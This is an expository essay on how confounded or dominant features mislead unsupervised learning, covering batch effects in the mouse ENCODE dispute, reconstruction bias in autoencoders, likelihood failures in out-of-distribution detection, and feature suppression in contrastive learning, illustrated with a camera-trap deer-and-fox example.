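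Batch effects are common and often large. *Adjusting for Batch Effects in DNA Methylation Microarray Data, a Lesson Learned* cites a 2007 publication that found batch among the top three sources of variation in eight of nine gene expression studies. It also describes a comparison of two ethnic groups in which most of the European data was measured two years before the Asian data. The year of measurement could therefore have produced many of the differences that the original researchers attributed to ethnicity.

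A batch effect can dominate the distance between two samples even if it barely changes any single gene. Irizarry (2015), in *Is it species or is it batch?*, explains that the squared distance is the sum of the squared differences for each gene. If changing machines shifts 400 genes by one unit each, it adds 400 to the squared distance, as much as shifting a single gene by 20 units. Standardising each gene separately doesn't remove this effect, because the shifted genes still move together.

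A batch effect can also pass an ordinary check for a real pattern, because if an analyst holds back some samples from each batch, the same grouping will appear among them. The grouping may vanish only when another laboratory repeats the study, or when the same laboratory assigns the samples to batches differently. Whether the pattern counts as real therefore depends on which samples the analyst considers to come from the same source.

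### The mouse ENCODE dispute

Researchers use mice to study human disease partly because they expect a mouse heart to work much like a human heart. In *A comparative encyclopedia of DNA elements in the mouse genome* (2014), the Mouse ENCODE Consortium mapped gene activity and its regulation across many mouse tissues and compared the results with the human genome. The samples grouped by species more than by tissue, a pattern confirmed in a companion paper by Shin Lin and colleagues. Gene expression in the mouse heart looked more like that of the mouse brain or liver than that of the human heart (Madhusoodanan, *Batch Effect Behind Species-Specific Results?*).

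Gilad and Mizrahi-Man (2015), in *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data*, point out that the result, if it were true in general, would cast doubt on the usefulness of mice as a model for human biology. It would also challenge the view that related networks of genes give an organ its identity across species.

Biologists had encountered a similar claim in 2005, when a comparison of human and mouse tissues found that any human tissue resembled other human tissues more than it resembled its mouse counterpart. Irizarry recounts that the researchers had measured the two species with different devices, called microarrays. Two follow-up papers attributed the apparent dissimilarity to the devices. In 2010, he and his colleagues confirmed that, after they accounted for this difference, the same tissue in the two species shared many more expressed genes than different tissues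 of the two species did.

Lin and colleagues knew that the older data were vulnerable to this problem, because different laboratories had analysed the human and mouse samples at different times. They therefore based their comparison on 26 new samples from 13 tissues in each species, which one laboratory collected and processed with the same protocol.

The remaining problem was in the sequencing. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man used identifiers in the data files to find the machine, run and lane for each sample. They found five sequencing batches, and only one contained both species. Two batches were entirely human and two entirely mouse, and each human batch had a mouse counterpart with almost the same tissues. It was as if nearly all the deer photographs had been taken by day and nearly all the fox photographs by night. A split of such a collection would look correct to both the biologist and the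 technician, but neither could tell whether it had sorted the photographs by animal or by light.

Irizarry describes the problem with a short equation. For any gene,

observed difference = species difference + batch difference.

If the observed difference is 10, a species difference of 7 and a batch difference of 3 fit the data exactly as well as 3 and 7, or any other pair that sums to 10. Measuring more samples with the same layout would only give a more precise estimate of the total.

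Gilad and Mizrahi-Man first reproduced the original result. They ran PCA on 14,744 pairs of matching human and mouse genes, and the samples separated mainly by species. They had standardised every gene beforehand, but this did not remove the dominant grouping either.

They then repeated the analysis with ComBat, a program that estimates batch effects and subtracts them. Afterward, none of the first five components, which together accounted for 56% of the variance, separated the species. The sixth component did, but accounted for only 6%. A map of the correlations between samples now showed considerable grouping by tissue. The reanalysis also differed from the original in other ways, such as leaving out the least active genes, but only the batch correction had a drastic effect.

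This result does not show that tissue is the stronger biological pattern. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man acknowledge that subtracting the batch effect also removed most of any species effect, because batch and species almost coincided. They also admit that they find grouping by tissue more intuitive and would have been readier to accept analysis choices that favoured it. They call the original conclusions "unwarranted, not wrong", which seems the right conclusion to draw from their reanalysis.

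Vence reports in *Week in Review* that Michael Snyder, a member of the original team, was not convinced that the reanalysis affected the results. Lin then repeated the experiment on a small scale, with a layout in which species no longer coincided with lane or instrument. Irizarry reports in an update to his article that the new data confirmed the original grouping, which suggests that lane and instrument do not explain it.

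Lin's new data are better evidence on this narrow question than the corrected old data, because the new design separates species from sequencing batch. The new data don't rule out every technical explanation, since a new sequencing layout cannot remove differences that arose earlier, for example when researchers collected and prepared the tissues. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man showed that the original data could not distinguish the effect of species from that of sequencing batch, which is a weaker claim than that the batches caused the species grouping.

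Even if the species grouping is entirely biological, it may not be the pattern a researcher needs. A blog post, *mouse human transcriptomics and batch effects*, describes the PCA plot from Lin's new data. The species differ clearly, but matching tissues appear to line up on the second and third components. PCA puts the species difference first because it accounts for more of the variance than the tissue pattern does. The overall difference between species could be a nuisance for a researcher who wants to know whether the same genes distinguish heart from liver in both animals.

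Whether samples group first by tissue or by species also depends on which tissues and genes are compared, much as adding shape measurements affected which grouping came first for the photographs. Lin and colleagues suggested that earlier studies had found grouping by tissue because they focused on a few specialised tissues, which tend to express the most tissue-specific genes. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man expect some genes to group by species and others by tissue.

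### What batch correction can remove

Batch effects are common, and removing them works in some cases, such as the balanced collection of photographs. Suppose the biologist has a record of when each photograph was taken. For each feature, she subtracts the day average from every day photograph and the night average from every night photograph. This leaves brightness with a variance of only 0.25, while shape keeps its variance of 1.25. PCA and two-means then both find the species difference first.

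In the earlier variant, 80% of the fox pictures but only 20% of the deer pictures were taken at night. The day pictures therefore mostly show deer, and their average shape score is +0.6 instead of 0. Subtracting that average removes part of the difference between the species along with the difference in light. If every fox picture was taken at night and every deer picture during the day, the correction removes the whole difference between the species.

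| Share of photographs on which species and time coincide | Gap between the average deer and fox shape scores after correction | Species identified by a threshold at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 97.7% |
| 80% | 1.28 | 83% |
| 100% | 0 | 50% |

Without the correction, the same threshold would identify 97.7% of the animals in all three collections. In the last two, correcting the data leaves the biologist worse off, at least if she then uses the shape score.

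A more careful correction estimates the effects of species and time together. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man did this by including batch, species and tissue in their model. But this requires knowing the species of every example. Even then, it fails when species and time coincide completely, because there are no night-time deer to compare with daytime deer. Irizarry stresses that no existing correction method can fix such a design. He recommends assigning samples to batches at random before the experiment begins.

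Correction can also cause harm when no single batch dominates. *Using genome-wide expression compendia to study microorganisms* describes a study by Lee and colleagues, who simulated large collections of gene expression data, added technical variation from different numbers of sources, and tested how well they could still detect the original structure. Correction could be effective when there were few sources, but with many it was unnecessary and could begin to remove some of the biological signal. One plausible explanation is that many small, unrelated shifts partly cancel out, whereas estimating and subtracting each one creates more chances to remove something useful. The researchers could measure the loss because they knew the original structure of the simulated data, but an analyst with real unlabelled data usually cannot.

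*Exposome influences*, a review of work on Alzheimer's disease, similarly warns that correcting too little or too much for batch effects can distort later analyses. It recommends combining statistical correction with randomisation and with reference samples that laboratories can compare across batches. It also describes neural networks that learn representations unaffected by batch but still sensitive to the biology of interest.

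These networks may capture more complicated effects than subtracting averages does, but they face the same limit when batch and target overlap. If all the deer pictures come from the day and all the fox pictures from the night, a representation with no information about the time of day has no information about species either. With the 80% overlap, where the time of day carries about 0.28 bits about species, a representation that is independent of time can hold at most about 0.72 of the 1 bit needed to identify every animal.

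## Autoencoders and density models: why background detail dominates

The high-variance directions that PCA keeps are also the ones that let it rebuild the data with the least error. An autoencoder, the basic form of the networks in the disentanglement experiments, pursues the same aim with more flexible functions. Its encoder, f, turns a photograph x into a short list of numbers, and its decoder, g, turns the list back into a photograph x̂ = g(f(x)). Training adjusts both parts to minimise the squared error

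‖x̂ − x‖² = Σ_d (x̂_d − x_d)²,

averaged over the photographs, where d runs over the pixels. If both parts are linear, the autoencoder keeps the same directions as PCA. Later systems use the list in the middle, called the code, as their representation. The code is usually much shorter than the photograph, so it cannot hold everything, and the squared error determines what it keeps. (Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to study language models, limit the code in a different way.)

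### Counting pixels

Suppose a camera-trap frame has a million pixels and a fox fills 2% of it. The background then has 980,000 pixels, 49 times as many as the fox. If the objective is squared error with every pixel counted equally, an error of 1 grey level across the background adds as much to it as an error of 7 grey levels across the fox. If the biologist recognises the fox by its head, and the head is a tenth of the animal, an error of 22 grey levels there adds about as much as an error of 1 everywhere else.

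Suppose the code can hold only one number. Nightfall changes all million pixels, while replacing a deer with a fox changes 20,000. If each affected pixel changes by the same number of grey levels, recording the time of day removes 50 times as much squared error as recording the species.

The amount of code a background takes up depends on its detail as well as its area. A plain snowfield needs little more than one number for its brightness, which leaves the rest of the code for the animal. Leaves, grass and shadows take up much more of the code because each patch varies separately.

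### Reconstruction and recognition

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, measured how far this objective departs from the one a user cares about. They began with a linear model that has to rebuild images and predict their labels from the same code:

L = ‖WᵀVᵀX − Y‖² + λ‖ZᵀVᵀX − X‖².

X contains the images and Y contains their labels. V is the encoder, Z is the decoder, and W is a classifier that predicts the labels from the code. λ is the weight on reconstruction. When λ = 0, only the labels matter, and the solution is ordinary least-squares regression. As λ goes to infinity, the solution becomes PCA.

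Balestriero and LeCun worked out the best encoder for every value in between. It stays the same for all λ only if the directions that best summarise the images also best summarise the labels. They never found this in practice, so they defined a graded measure:

alignment(k) = ‖YᵀY P₁…ₖ‖² / ‖YᵀY P‖².

YᵀY is a table with a 1 for every pair of images in the same class and a 0 for every other pair. Each column of P lists the images' scores on one principal component, rescaled to length 1, and P₁…ₖ keeps the first k columns. The measure is therefore the share of the class structure that the first k components capture. In the earlier example, where each photograph has one brightness number and one shape number, alignment(1) is about 0 when the target is species and about 1 when it is time of day. With both components, it is 1 for either target.

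Across seven image collections, alignment was lower when the images were more realistic and the classes more numerous. It was lower on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, than on CIFAR-10, which has similar images in 10 classes. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small but varied photographs, alignment rose only in proportion to the size of the code, so full alignment needed a code as large as the image.

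Balestriero and LeCun proved that their analysis of a linear model also holds for a powerful nonlinear encoder with a linear decoder, and for any decoder at the start of training. For other cases, they relied on experiments, which support three claims.

The features that matter most for reconstructing an image can be less useful for recognising the object in it. In one experiment, researchers split TinyImageNet images into principal components and trained and tested a classifier on images rebuilt from only some of them. The classifier reached 45% accuracy with the top components, which hold 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the bottom components, which hold only 20%. (The two sets overlap slightly.) The top components mostly contain broad areas of light and colour, which are often not enough to identify an object.

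"Uninformative" in the paper's title is too strong for features that support 45% accuracy. The comparison also favours the bottom 20% in one respect, which is that it probably includes far more components than the top 90%, because variance in natural images falls off very quickly from one component to the next. Still, the result shows that selecting by variance also causes trouble with real photographs.

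**Reconstruction is ill-conditioned, so a model trained on it learns the useful features last.** The simplest case is a single linear layer trained by gradient descent to reproduce its input. Each training step multiplies the remaining error along a principal component by 1 − ηv, where v is the variance of that component and η is the step size. In the earlier example, brightness had a variance of 9.25 and shape had a variance of 1.25. If a step halves the error in brightness, it reduces the error in shape by only 7%. The error in brightness falls below 1% of its original value after 7 steps, while the error in shape takes 66.

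Balestriero and LeCun saw the same order in deep autoencoders of several designs. The reconstructed images can therefore look good long before the code is useful for recognition, and an engineer who judges training by eye may stop too early.

**Reconstruction is ill-posed, meaning that equally good solutions can differ greatly in usefulness.** In one experiment, pairs of autoencoders were trained on ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Both autoencoders in a pair had the same settings, but one was also trained to predict the labels from its code. At the same reconstruction error, the accuracy of a linear probe trained to predict the labels from the code ranged from 50% to almost 90%. The gap remained with a nonlinear probe, so it was not just due to useful information being stored in a form that a linear probe could not use.

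This is probably the most important of the three results for anyone without labels. The better autoencoder needed labels to become better, and no one could have told from its training or test error that it was better. Locatello and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they tried to identify disentangled models by reconstruction error.

The main exception is images without backgrounds, for which reconstruction and classification aligned well even when the code was only 20% of the size of the input, and the advantage of the bottom components disappeared. Cropping each photograph to the animal, as Markoff and colleagues did, should therefore help an autoencoder considerably, but it requires someone to know that the animal is the part to keep.

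### Hiding pixels and adding noise

A denoising autoencoder is trained to rebuild an image from a damaged copy. Two common kinds of damage are additive Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel by a small random amount, and masking, which hides some pixels or patches. Balestriero and LeCun found that, of the two, only masking can better align reconstruction with recognition.

They proved the negative result for linear models. Without noise, PCA ranks each component by its variance v. With Gaussian noise of variance s, the ranking uses

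v² / (v + s)

instead. This quantity always rises with v, so the order of the components doesn't change, and the encoder keeps the same ones whatever the noise level. The noise does rescale them, but a classifier can undo that.

Masking can change the order. Suppose an image has five pixels and the code has room for one number. One pixel shows a leaf that flickers independently of everything else, with a variance of 5. The other four lie along an animal's outline and always change together, each with a variance of 1.

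| Damage to the image | Squared error removed by recording the leaf | Squared error removed by recording the outline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 |
| Gaussian noise of variance 1 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Each pixel hidden half the time | 2.5 | 3.2 |

When the leaf pixel is hidden, nothing else in the image helps to restore it, whereas any visible part of the outline helps to restore the rest. Masking therefore favours patterns that extend across the image over isolated detail.

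That is often an advantage for recognising objects, but it wouldn't solve the biologist's problem. Daylight affects even more of the image than an outline does, so a model can infer the brightness of all the hidden patches from one visible patch. Training would still strongly favour a masked autoencoder that records the time of day.

The evidence for masking is also less general than the proof about Gaussian noise. Balestriero and LeCun calculated masking's effect separately for each dataset and found that it depended on the size of the patches and the share of the image hidden. Masking helped on CIFAR-100, where alignment was poor. On a dataset of Arabic digits, where alignment was already high, it hurt unless the patches were single pixels. An engineer can check without labels whether a kind of noise affects the features, but whether the effect is good depends on the target.

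### Pixel prediction at scale

Masked autoencoders made reconstruction competitive again as a way to train image models. Their encoder processes only the visible patches, which saves computation, and the decoder fills in the rest. Balestriero and LeCun report that masking raised accuracy on ImageNet from about 50% to 74%. They also point to two remaining weaknesses that fit their account. Performance was still improving after 1,600 passes through the data, and fine-tuning the whole network with labels raised accuracy from about 70% to 84%.

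The main alternative is joint embedding, which trains a network to give similar representations to different views of the same image without requiring it to rebuild pixels. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) still describes pixel prediction as highly scalable but typically worse at capturing what an image shows. This is a remark about earlier work, not a new measurement.

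The best recent evidence on the other side comes from Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*. They trained Pixio, an enhanced masked autoencoder, on two billion web images, with a harder prediction task and a more capable network than earlier versions. They report that it matched or outperformed DINOv3, a well-known joint-embedding model, at a similar scale on tasks including depth estimation, 3D scene reconstruction, dividing images into labelled regions, and robot learning.

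Pixio is strong evidence against the view that predicting pixels cannot produce useful features. It is weaker evidence against Balestriero and LeCun, who measured how accurately objects were named. Depth and layout depend on much of the image, including the background, so reconstruction should do relatively well on them. Pixio also combines a larger dataset, a harder task, a better network and automated image selection, so it is difficult to say how much scale alone contributed.

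*DIME* (2026), a study of face images, says that masked models of natural images benefit from more data mainly when they are also large and trained for a long time. This would be expected if the models learn useful features last. Joint embedding and the prediction of masked patches are also merging as approaches, and DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, already combined them.

So the criticism seems right about what the objective rewards, but not about what a large, well-designed system can learn. A biologist with a modest image collection and a short training run has more reason to worry about it than a company with two billion images.

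### Unfamiliar images with high likelihoods

If a model assumes that each pixel equals its predicted value plus Gaussian noise of a fixed size, minimising squared error also maximises the likelihood of the training images. Density models optimise likelihood more directly, by learning a function p(x) that is meant to be high for inputs like the training data and low for others.

This suggests a way to detect unfamiliar inputs, which researchers call out-of-distribution. The biologist could train a density model on photographs of deer and foxes and have it flag any new photograph with a low likelihood, such as the first one of a badger. The idea dates back to at least 1994.

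Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that a density model can assign higher likelihood to images unlike its training data than to new images of the kind it was trained on. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a collection of house numbers. They expressed likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more probable image. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the house numbers.

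The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and tested on handwritten digits (MNIST), and with two other kinds of density model. Averaging five models made almost no difference, and stopping the training early would not have helped. Images of a constant colour scored best, at 0.589 bits. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood than house numbers.

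Their explanation is that the house numbers have roughly the same average as CIFAR-10 but vary less around it. A one-dimensional case shows why this matters. Suppose a model is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ², which fits the training data perfectly. Other data with mean 0 and variance s² then have an average log-likelihood of

−½ log(2πσ²) − s²/(2σ²),

which rises as s² falls. The foreign data score higher than the training data whenever they vary less, even though the model has made no mistake about the training data.

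For images, the argument relies on an approximation and applies to a restricted version of Glow. It implies that reducing an image's variance should raise its likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this by moving the pixels of each image towards mid-grey, and the likelihood rose. If the argument is right, the biologist's alarm could easily miss a badger in front of a plain, dark background, while a fox in dappled sunlight might set it off.

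*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed a test that flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin. Typical sequences have about 600 heads and are individually less probable. The test detected the foreign images in several of the difficult cases, but it cannot work when foreign images receive the same range of likelihoods as familiar ones.

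### Background statistics and likelihood ratios

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, traced the problem to the background. They used a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, so that the log-likelihood of an image is a sum with one term per pixel:

log p(x) = Σ_d log p(x_d | x₁, …, x_{d−1}).

The fox has the same disadvantage here as with squared error. If a plainer background makes each of its 980,000 pixels just 0.1 bits more predictable, the image's log-likelihood rises by 98,000 bits. Each of the animal's 20,000 pixels would have to be 4.9 bits more surprising to cancel that out.

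Ren and colleagues trained a model on images of clothing and found a correlation of 0.85 between an image's likelihood and its share of black background pixels. Handwritten digits have more black background than clothing, so the model gave them higher likelihoods. Similarly, the likelihood of short DNA sequences from bacteria depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C, which is a general property of a genome and often does little to distinguish one group of bacteria from another.

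Their remedy is to train a second model on the same data after replacing some of the pixels or letters at random, usually 10–20% of them. This damages specific structure but leaves the general statistics largely intact. The score for a new input is the log of the likelihood ratio,

log p(x) − log p₀(x),

where p₀ is the second model. If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels and the score depends on the rest.

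Ren and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen foreign one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Familiar data | Foreign data | AUROC with likelihood | AUROC with likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.091 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.931 |
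| Bacteria discovered before 2011 | Bacteria discovered after 2016 | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The improvement on images is very large. It is much smaller, but still useful, on the bacteria, which are probably closer to a real application because the new classes are related to the old ones. Using the method also requires some idea of what counts as foreign. Ren and colleagues chose the amount of random replacement using other foreign data, although they say simulated examples can serve instead.

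The ratio could also prevent the technician from detecting a broken flash, because a broken flash changes the frame's general brightness, which the second model cancels.

### What normalising flows learn

In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) examined how the models work internally. Glow is a normalising flow, a model that converts an image into simple random noise through a series of reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, the model can calculate the exact likelihood of any image. In each step, a small network uses some of the pixels to determine how to shift and rescale the others. The likelihood is high when the network predicts those other pixels accurately.

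In many flows the two sets of pixels alternate like the squares of a chessboard, so the easiest way to predict a pixel is to copy its neighbours. This works on nearly any image. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a flow trained only on clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits equally well. Its predictions were best in large areas of one colour, which helps explain why simple images and plain backgrounds score so highly.

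They then made the shortcut harder to use by hiding the top or bottom half of the image at each step. The flow learned a different shortcut, in which an early step stored information about one half in the other half and a later step retrieved it. Forcing the information through a narrow bottleneck worked better. A flow trained on clothing then gave digits a lower likelihood than clothing, but one trained on faces still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

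The flows could tell the collections apart. Kirichenko and colleagues explicitly trained them to give one foreign collection a low likelihood, and the flows learned to do this, but a third collection could still score as highly as the familiar images. The ordinary objective does little to make a flow learn the distinction. Kirichenko and colleagues proved that for any bounded density and any finite set of foreign images, another density gives the training images exactly the same likelihood and the foreign images an arbitrarily high one.

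The density in their proof gives zero likelihood to most new images from the training source, so a check on held-out images would expose the flaw. A small change avoids this by taking 0.1% of the probability evenly from everywhere and concentrating it tightly around the foreign images. Every familiar image, old or new, then loses at most about 0.0014 bits of log-likelihood, too little for any realistic check to detect, while the foreign images can still have arbitrarily high likelihood. Which density a model learns therefore depends on its inductive bias, much as with the clustering methods discussed earlier.

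### Likelihoods of representations

The basic failure persists in newer models. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) describes it as common across likelihood-based models, including the diffusion models behind many image generators, and worse when the training images are more complex than the foreign ones. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which calls the failure the likelihood paradox, lists likelihood ratios, typicality tests and corrections for image complexity among the remedies, but criticizes them all for reducing the model's output to one or a few numbers.

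As another remedy, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a flow to image representations from a network already trained on ImageNet, instead of to pixels. AUROC rose from 0.06 to 0.73 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, and from 0.06 to almost 1 for distinguishing faces from house numbers. The representations were more than half the size of the original images, so their smaller size cannot fully explain the improvement. Flows also did reasonably well on tables of particle-physics measurements, where each column already describes something meaningful.

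Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a modern diffusion model in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*. They report that likelihood performs about as well as the best current methods when calculated from the representations of existing encoders, and they argue that the problem comes from properties of pixel space, not from likelihood itself.

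This helps the biologist if the encoder records what she cares about. A badger should receive a low likelihood if the encoder distinguishes species well, but a badger in a familiar clearing may receive an ordinary one if the encoder mainly records scenery and light. A factory-inspection detector that relied on high-frequency detail shows that such detail isn't a safe default either.

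## Contrastive learning: how easy features crowd out useful ones

Autoencoders and density models have to account for every pixel, including the leaves behind the fox. Contrastive learning instead trains an encoder to match altered copies of the same photograph, so the encoder can ignore any detail that doesn't help with matching. It can ignore the leaves, but it may also ignore the fox if other features are enough to match the copies.

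A widely used version is SimCLR, which *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026) still takes as its main point of comparison. It repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of photographs and make two altered copies of each. The alterations, called augmentations, are random changes such as cropping or shifting the colours.
2. Run every copy through the encoder to get a representation, and run that through a small extra network to get a vector z of length 1. (Engineers usually discard the extra network after training.)
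3. Compare each copy with its partner, the other copy of the same photograph, and with copies of other photographs, called negatives. The similarity of two vectors is their dot product, which runs from 1 for identical vectors to −1 for opposite ones.
4. Adjust both networks so that partners become more similar and other pairs less similar.

The usual objective is the InfoNCE loss. For one copy it is

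L = −log [ exp(z·z⁺/τ) / ( exp(z·z⁺/τ) + Σᵢ exp(z·zᵢ⁻/τ) ) ],

where z⁺ is the partner's vector and the zᵢ⁻ are the negatives. The fraction works like the probability of picking the right partner from a line-up. The number τ, called the temperature, controls how much the closest negatives count, and a small τ concentrates the loss on them.

A feature can lower this loss if both copies of a photograph share it and other photographs differ in it. Species is such a feature, but so are the time of day and the position of a branch.

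### Sixteen photographs and a four-bit stamp

Suppose a batch contains 16 camera-trap photographs, four from each combination of species and time. The camera prints a tiny stamp in the corner of each photograph, made of four squares that are each black or white. This allows 2⁴ = 16 possible stamps, and every photograph in the batch has a different one. The augmentations leave the stamp intact. The arithmetic is simpler if each copy has 16 candidate matches, namely its partner and one copy of each of the other 15 photographs.

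| What the encoder records | Candidates it cannot tell apart | Loss in bits (τ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 4 |
| Species | 8 | 3 |
| Time of day | 8 | 3 |
| Species and time of day | 4 | 2 |
| Stamp | 1 | 0.04 |

The last row assumes that the encoder writes each square as +½ or −½, so that partners have similarity 1 and the closest negatives have similarity 0.5. Without the stamp, recording the species would lower the loss by a full bit. Once the encoder records the stamp, nothing else can lower the loss by more than 0.04 bits, so the objective barely rewards recording the species as well, though it doesn't penalise it.

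In a larger batch, the stamp alone is less able to tell the photographs apart. Among 1,024 photographs, about 64 would share each stamp, and the encoder would need other features to separate them. But each doubling of the batch adds only one bit to the information needed to tell the images apart, so enlarging the batch soon becomes impractical. Exhausting a 30-bit feature would take a batch of more than a billion images.

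### Experiments with competing features

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), who give that billion-image figure in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, measured the effect in controlled experiments. They call it feature suppression, meaning that the representation loses one feature because another already satisfies the objective. For example, two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a network can match them without recognising any object. Random colour shifts solve that problem, but Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the available augmentations don't remove the easy feature.

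In one experiment, researchers copied a handwritten digit onto nine places in each ImageNet photograph and varied how many different digit images they used. With more digit images, a digit better identified its photograph. As the number increased, linear probes on SimCLR's features classified the digits more accurately and the objects much less accurately. The change hardly affected a supervised network trained on the object labels.

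In another experiment, which used no artificial overlay, Chen and colleagues placed two digits on a blank canvas 112 pixels wide, kept one at 20 pixels, and enlarged the other. After training, they tested how well a linear probe could identify the small digit.

| Width of the other digit | Supervised | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.7% |
| 40 pixels | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.3% |
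| 50 pixels | 99.2% | 96.5% | 87.5% |
| 60 pixels | 99.1% | 88.5% | 24.9% |
| 80 pixels | 99.0% | 39.9% | 20.3% |

An untrained network with random weights scored about 16.5%, so SimCLR learned almost nothing about the small digit at the higher temperature. Its accuracy on the large digit was still 99.4%. The difference in size seems to explain the poor result on the small digit. Crowding alone does not, because SimCLR still scored about 99% after training on canvases with eight digits of equal size. SimCLR may similarly miss a small fox beside a large, distinctive tree, at least if the batch mixes photographs from many cameras.

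Chen and colleagues also added channels of random bits next to the red, green and blue channels of each image. Each bit had the same value at every pixel and in both copies, much like the stamp. A few bits cut accuracy sharply on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits reduced accuracy to that of a network that ignores the colour channels. Other contrastive losses, other batch sizes and a memory of past negatives did not prevent this. A preliminary test of BYOL, a method without negatives, showed the same problem.

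The random bits hardly harmed a variational autoencoder of the same size. This makes sense, because an autoencoder is trained to reduce pixel error, and encoding a stamp in the corner removes very little of it. A contrastive model is trained to tell images apart, and the stamp is almost enough to do that by itself.

These experiments date from 2020 and used networks that are small by current standards. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many of their images are not fully realistic. The percentages are therefore best read as historical results. The reasoning about the stamp applies to the objective at any scale, but how much it matters in practice depends on whether real photographs contain equally convenient features.

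### Adding reconstruction

The two objectives have different weaknesses, so combining them is a natural remedy. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, trained an encoder both on a contrastive task and to restore the input, for example by filling in a missing patch. If the encoder leaves out information about the fox, the contrastive loss may stay low, but the restoration error rises.

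They also offer an explanation of why contrastive training can get stuck. Suppose an encoder's vectors are too short to hold everything about an image, and it has reached the lowest loss possible at that length. Padding every vector with zeros leaves the dot products the same, so the loss is unchanged and its slope is still zero. The longer vectors have room for more features, but training does not start using it because the slope is zero. The loss at such a point can also be very close to the best possible, because the best value barely improves once vectors have more than about 200 numbers.

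The proof allows these points to be either saddle points or true local minima, and training can often escape a saddle point. It therefore shows that suppression is possible at high dimensions, but doesn't show that it is likely. Li and colleagues report large gains from the combined method on four datasets. One was a set of face images, where contrastive features favoured ethnicity and did poorly on age and gender. No augmentation could easily remove ethnicity from these images without making the features less useful to someone who needs that information.

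Adding a reconstruction objective brings back reconstruction's bias towards large areas. For the biologist, the combined method probably helps more against a stamp than against daylight, because both objectives favour daylight.

### When the loss cannot decide

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) formally define suppression in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* They assume that independent features, such as colour and shape, generate each image. An encoder suppresses a feature if its outputs have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes. For example, an encoder that suppresses species produces the same distribution of outputs for deer as for foxes. An encoder distinguishes a feature if different values always produce outputs in separate regions, so the outputs for deer and foxes would never overlap. Many encoders fall between these two extremes.

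*Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, which applies contrastive learning to leukaemia diagnosis, defines suppression relative to a set of target features. A representation suppresses features if it loses at least one of them. The advantage of this definition is that it takes the purpose into account. If a biologist needs only the species, an encoder that keeps the species but loses the stamp does not count as suppressing features.

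Robinson and colleagues then proved that the InfoNCE loss may be indifferent between keeping and dropping a feature. As the number of negatives grows, the loss approaches, apart from a constant,

(1/2τ) E‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖² + E log E exp(f(x⁺)·f(x⁻)/τ),

where f is the encoder and E is an average. The squared distance is smallest when both copies of a photograph get the same vector. The remaining term is smallest when the vectors of different photographs spread evenly over a sphere. Now suppose that colour and shape are each spread evenly over such a sphere and survive augmentation. An encoder that outputs only the colour meets both conditions, and so does one that outputs only the shape. For any feature, the best possible loss is available both to an encoder that suppresses it and to one that distinguishes it.

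Better optimisation therefore cannot guarantee that a feature survives. The assumption of an even spread is strong, though, and a feature with two values, such as deer or fox, doesn't satisfy it. Training may even favour a more detailed feature over a two-valued one, because only the more detailed feature can spread the vectors over a sphere.

Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders on images that varied in colour, shape and texture, with ten values of each, and seven on photographs of objects with digits laid over them. Encoders with lower contrastive loss had lower error on colour and digits but higher error on shape, texture and objects. These are correlations across models with different settings, and seven is a small sample, but they are good evidence that the model with the lowest contrastive loss may not be the best one for a given task.

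### Harder negatives and their cost

An encoder that relies on colour has trouble telling photographs apart only when their colours are similar. Robinson and colleagues therefore tried to bring out other features by giving more weight to similar negatives. They did this by lowering the temperature or by sampling difficult examples. The encoder then represented shape and texture better, but colour worse.

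Their theorem explains the trade-off. If all the photographs in a comparison share a feature, every encoder that minimises the limiting loss suppresses that feature, because the feature cannot help with the matching. The biologist could use this by filling each batch entirely with night photographs or entirely with day photographs. The time of day would then stop helping, and species would become more useful. Filling each batch with a single species would do the opposite.

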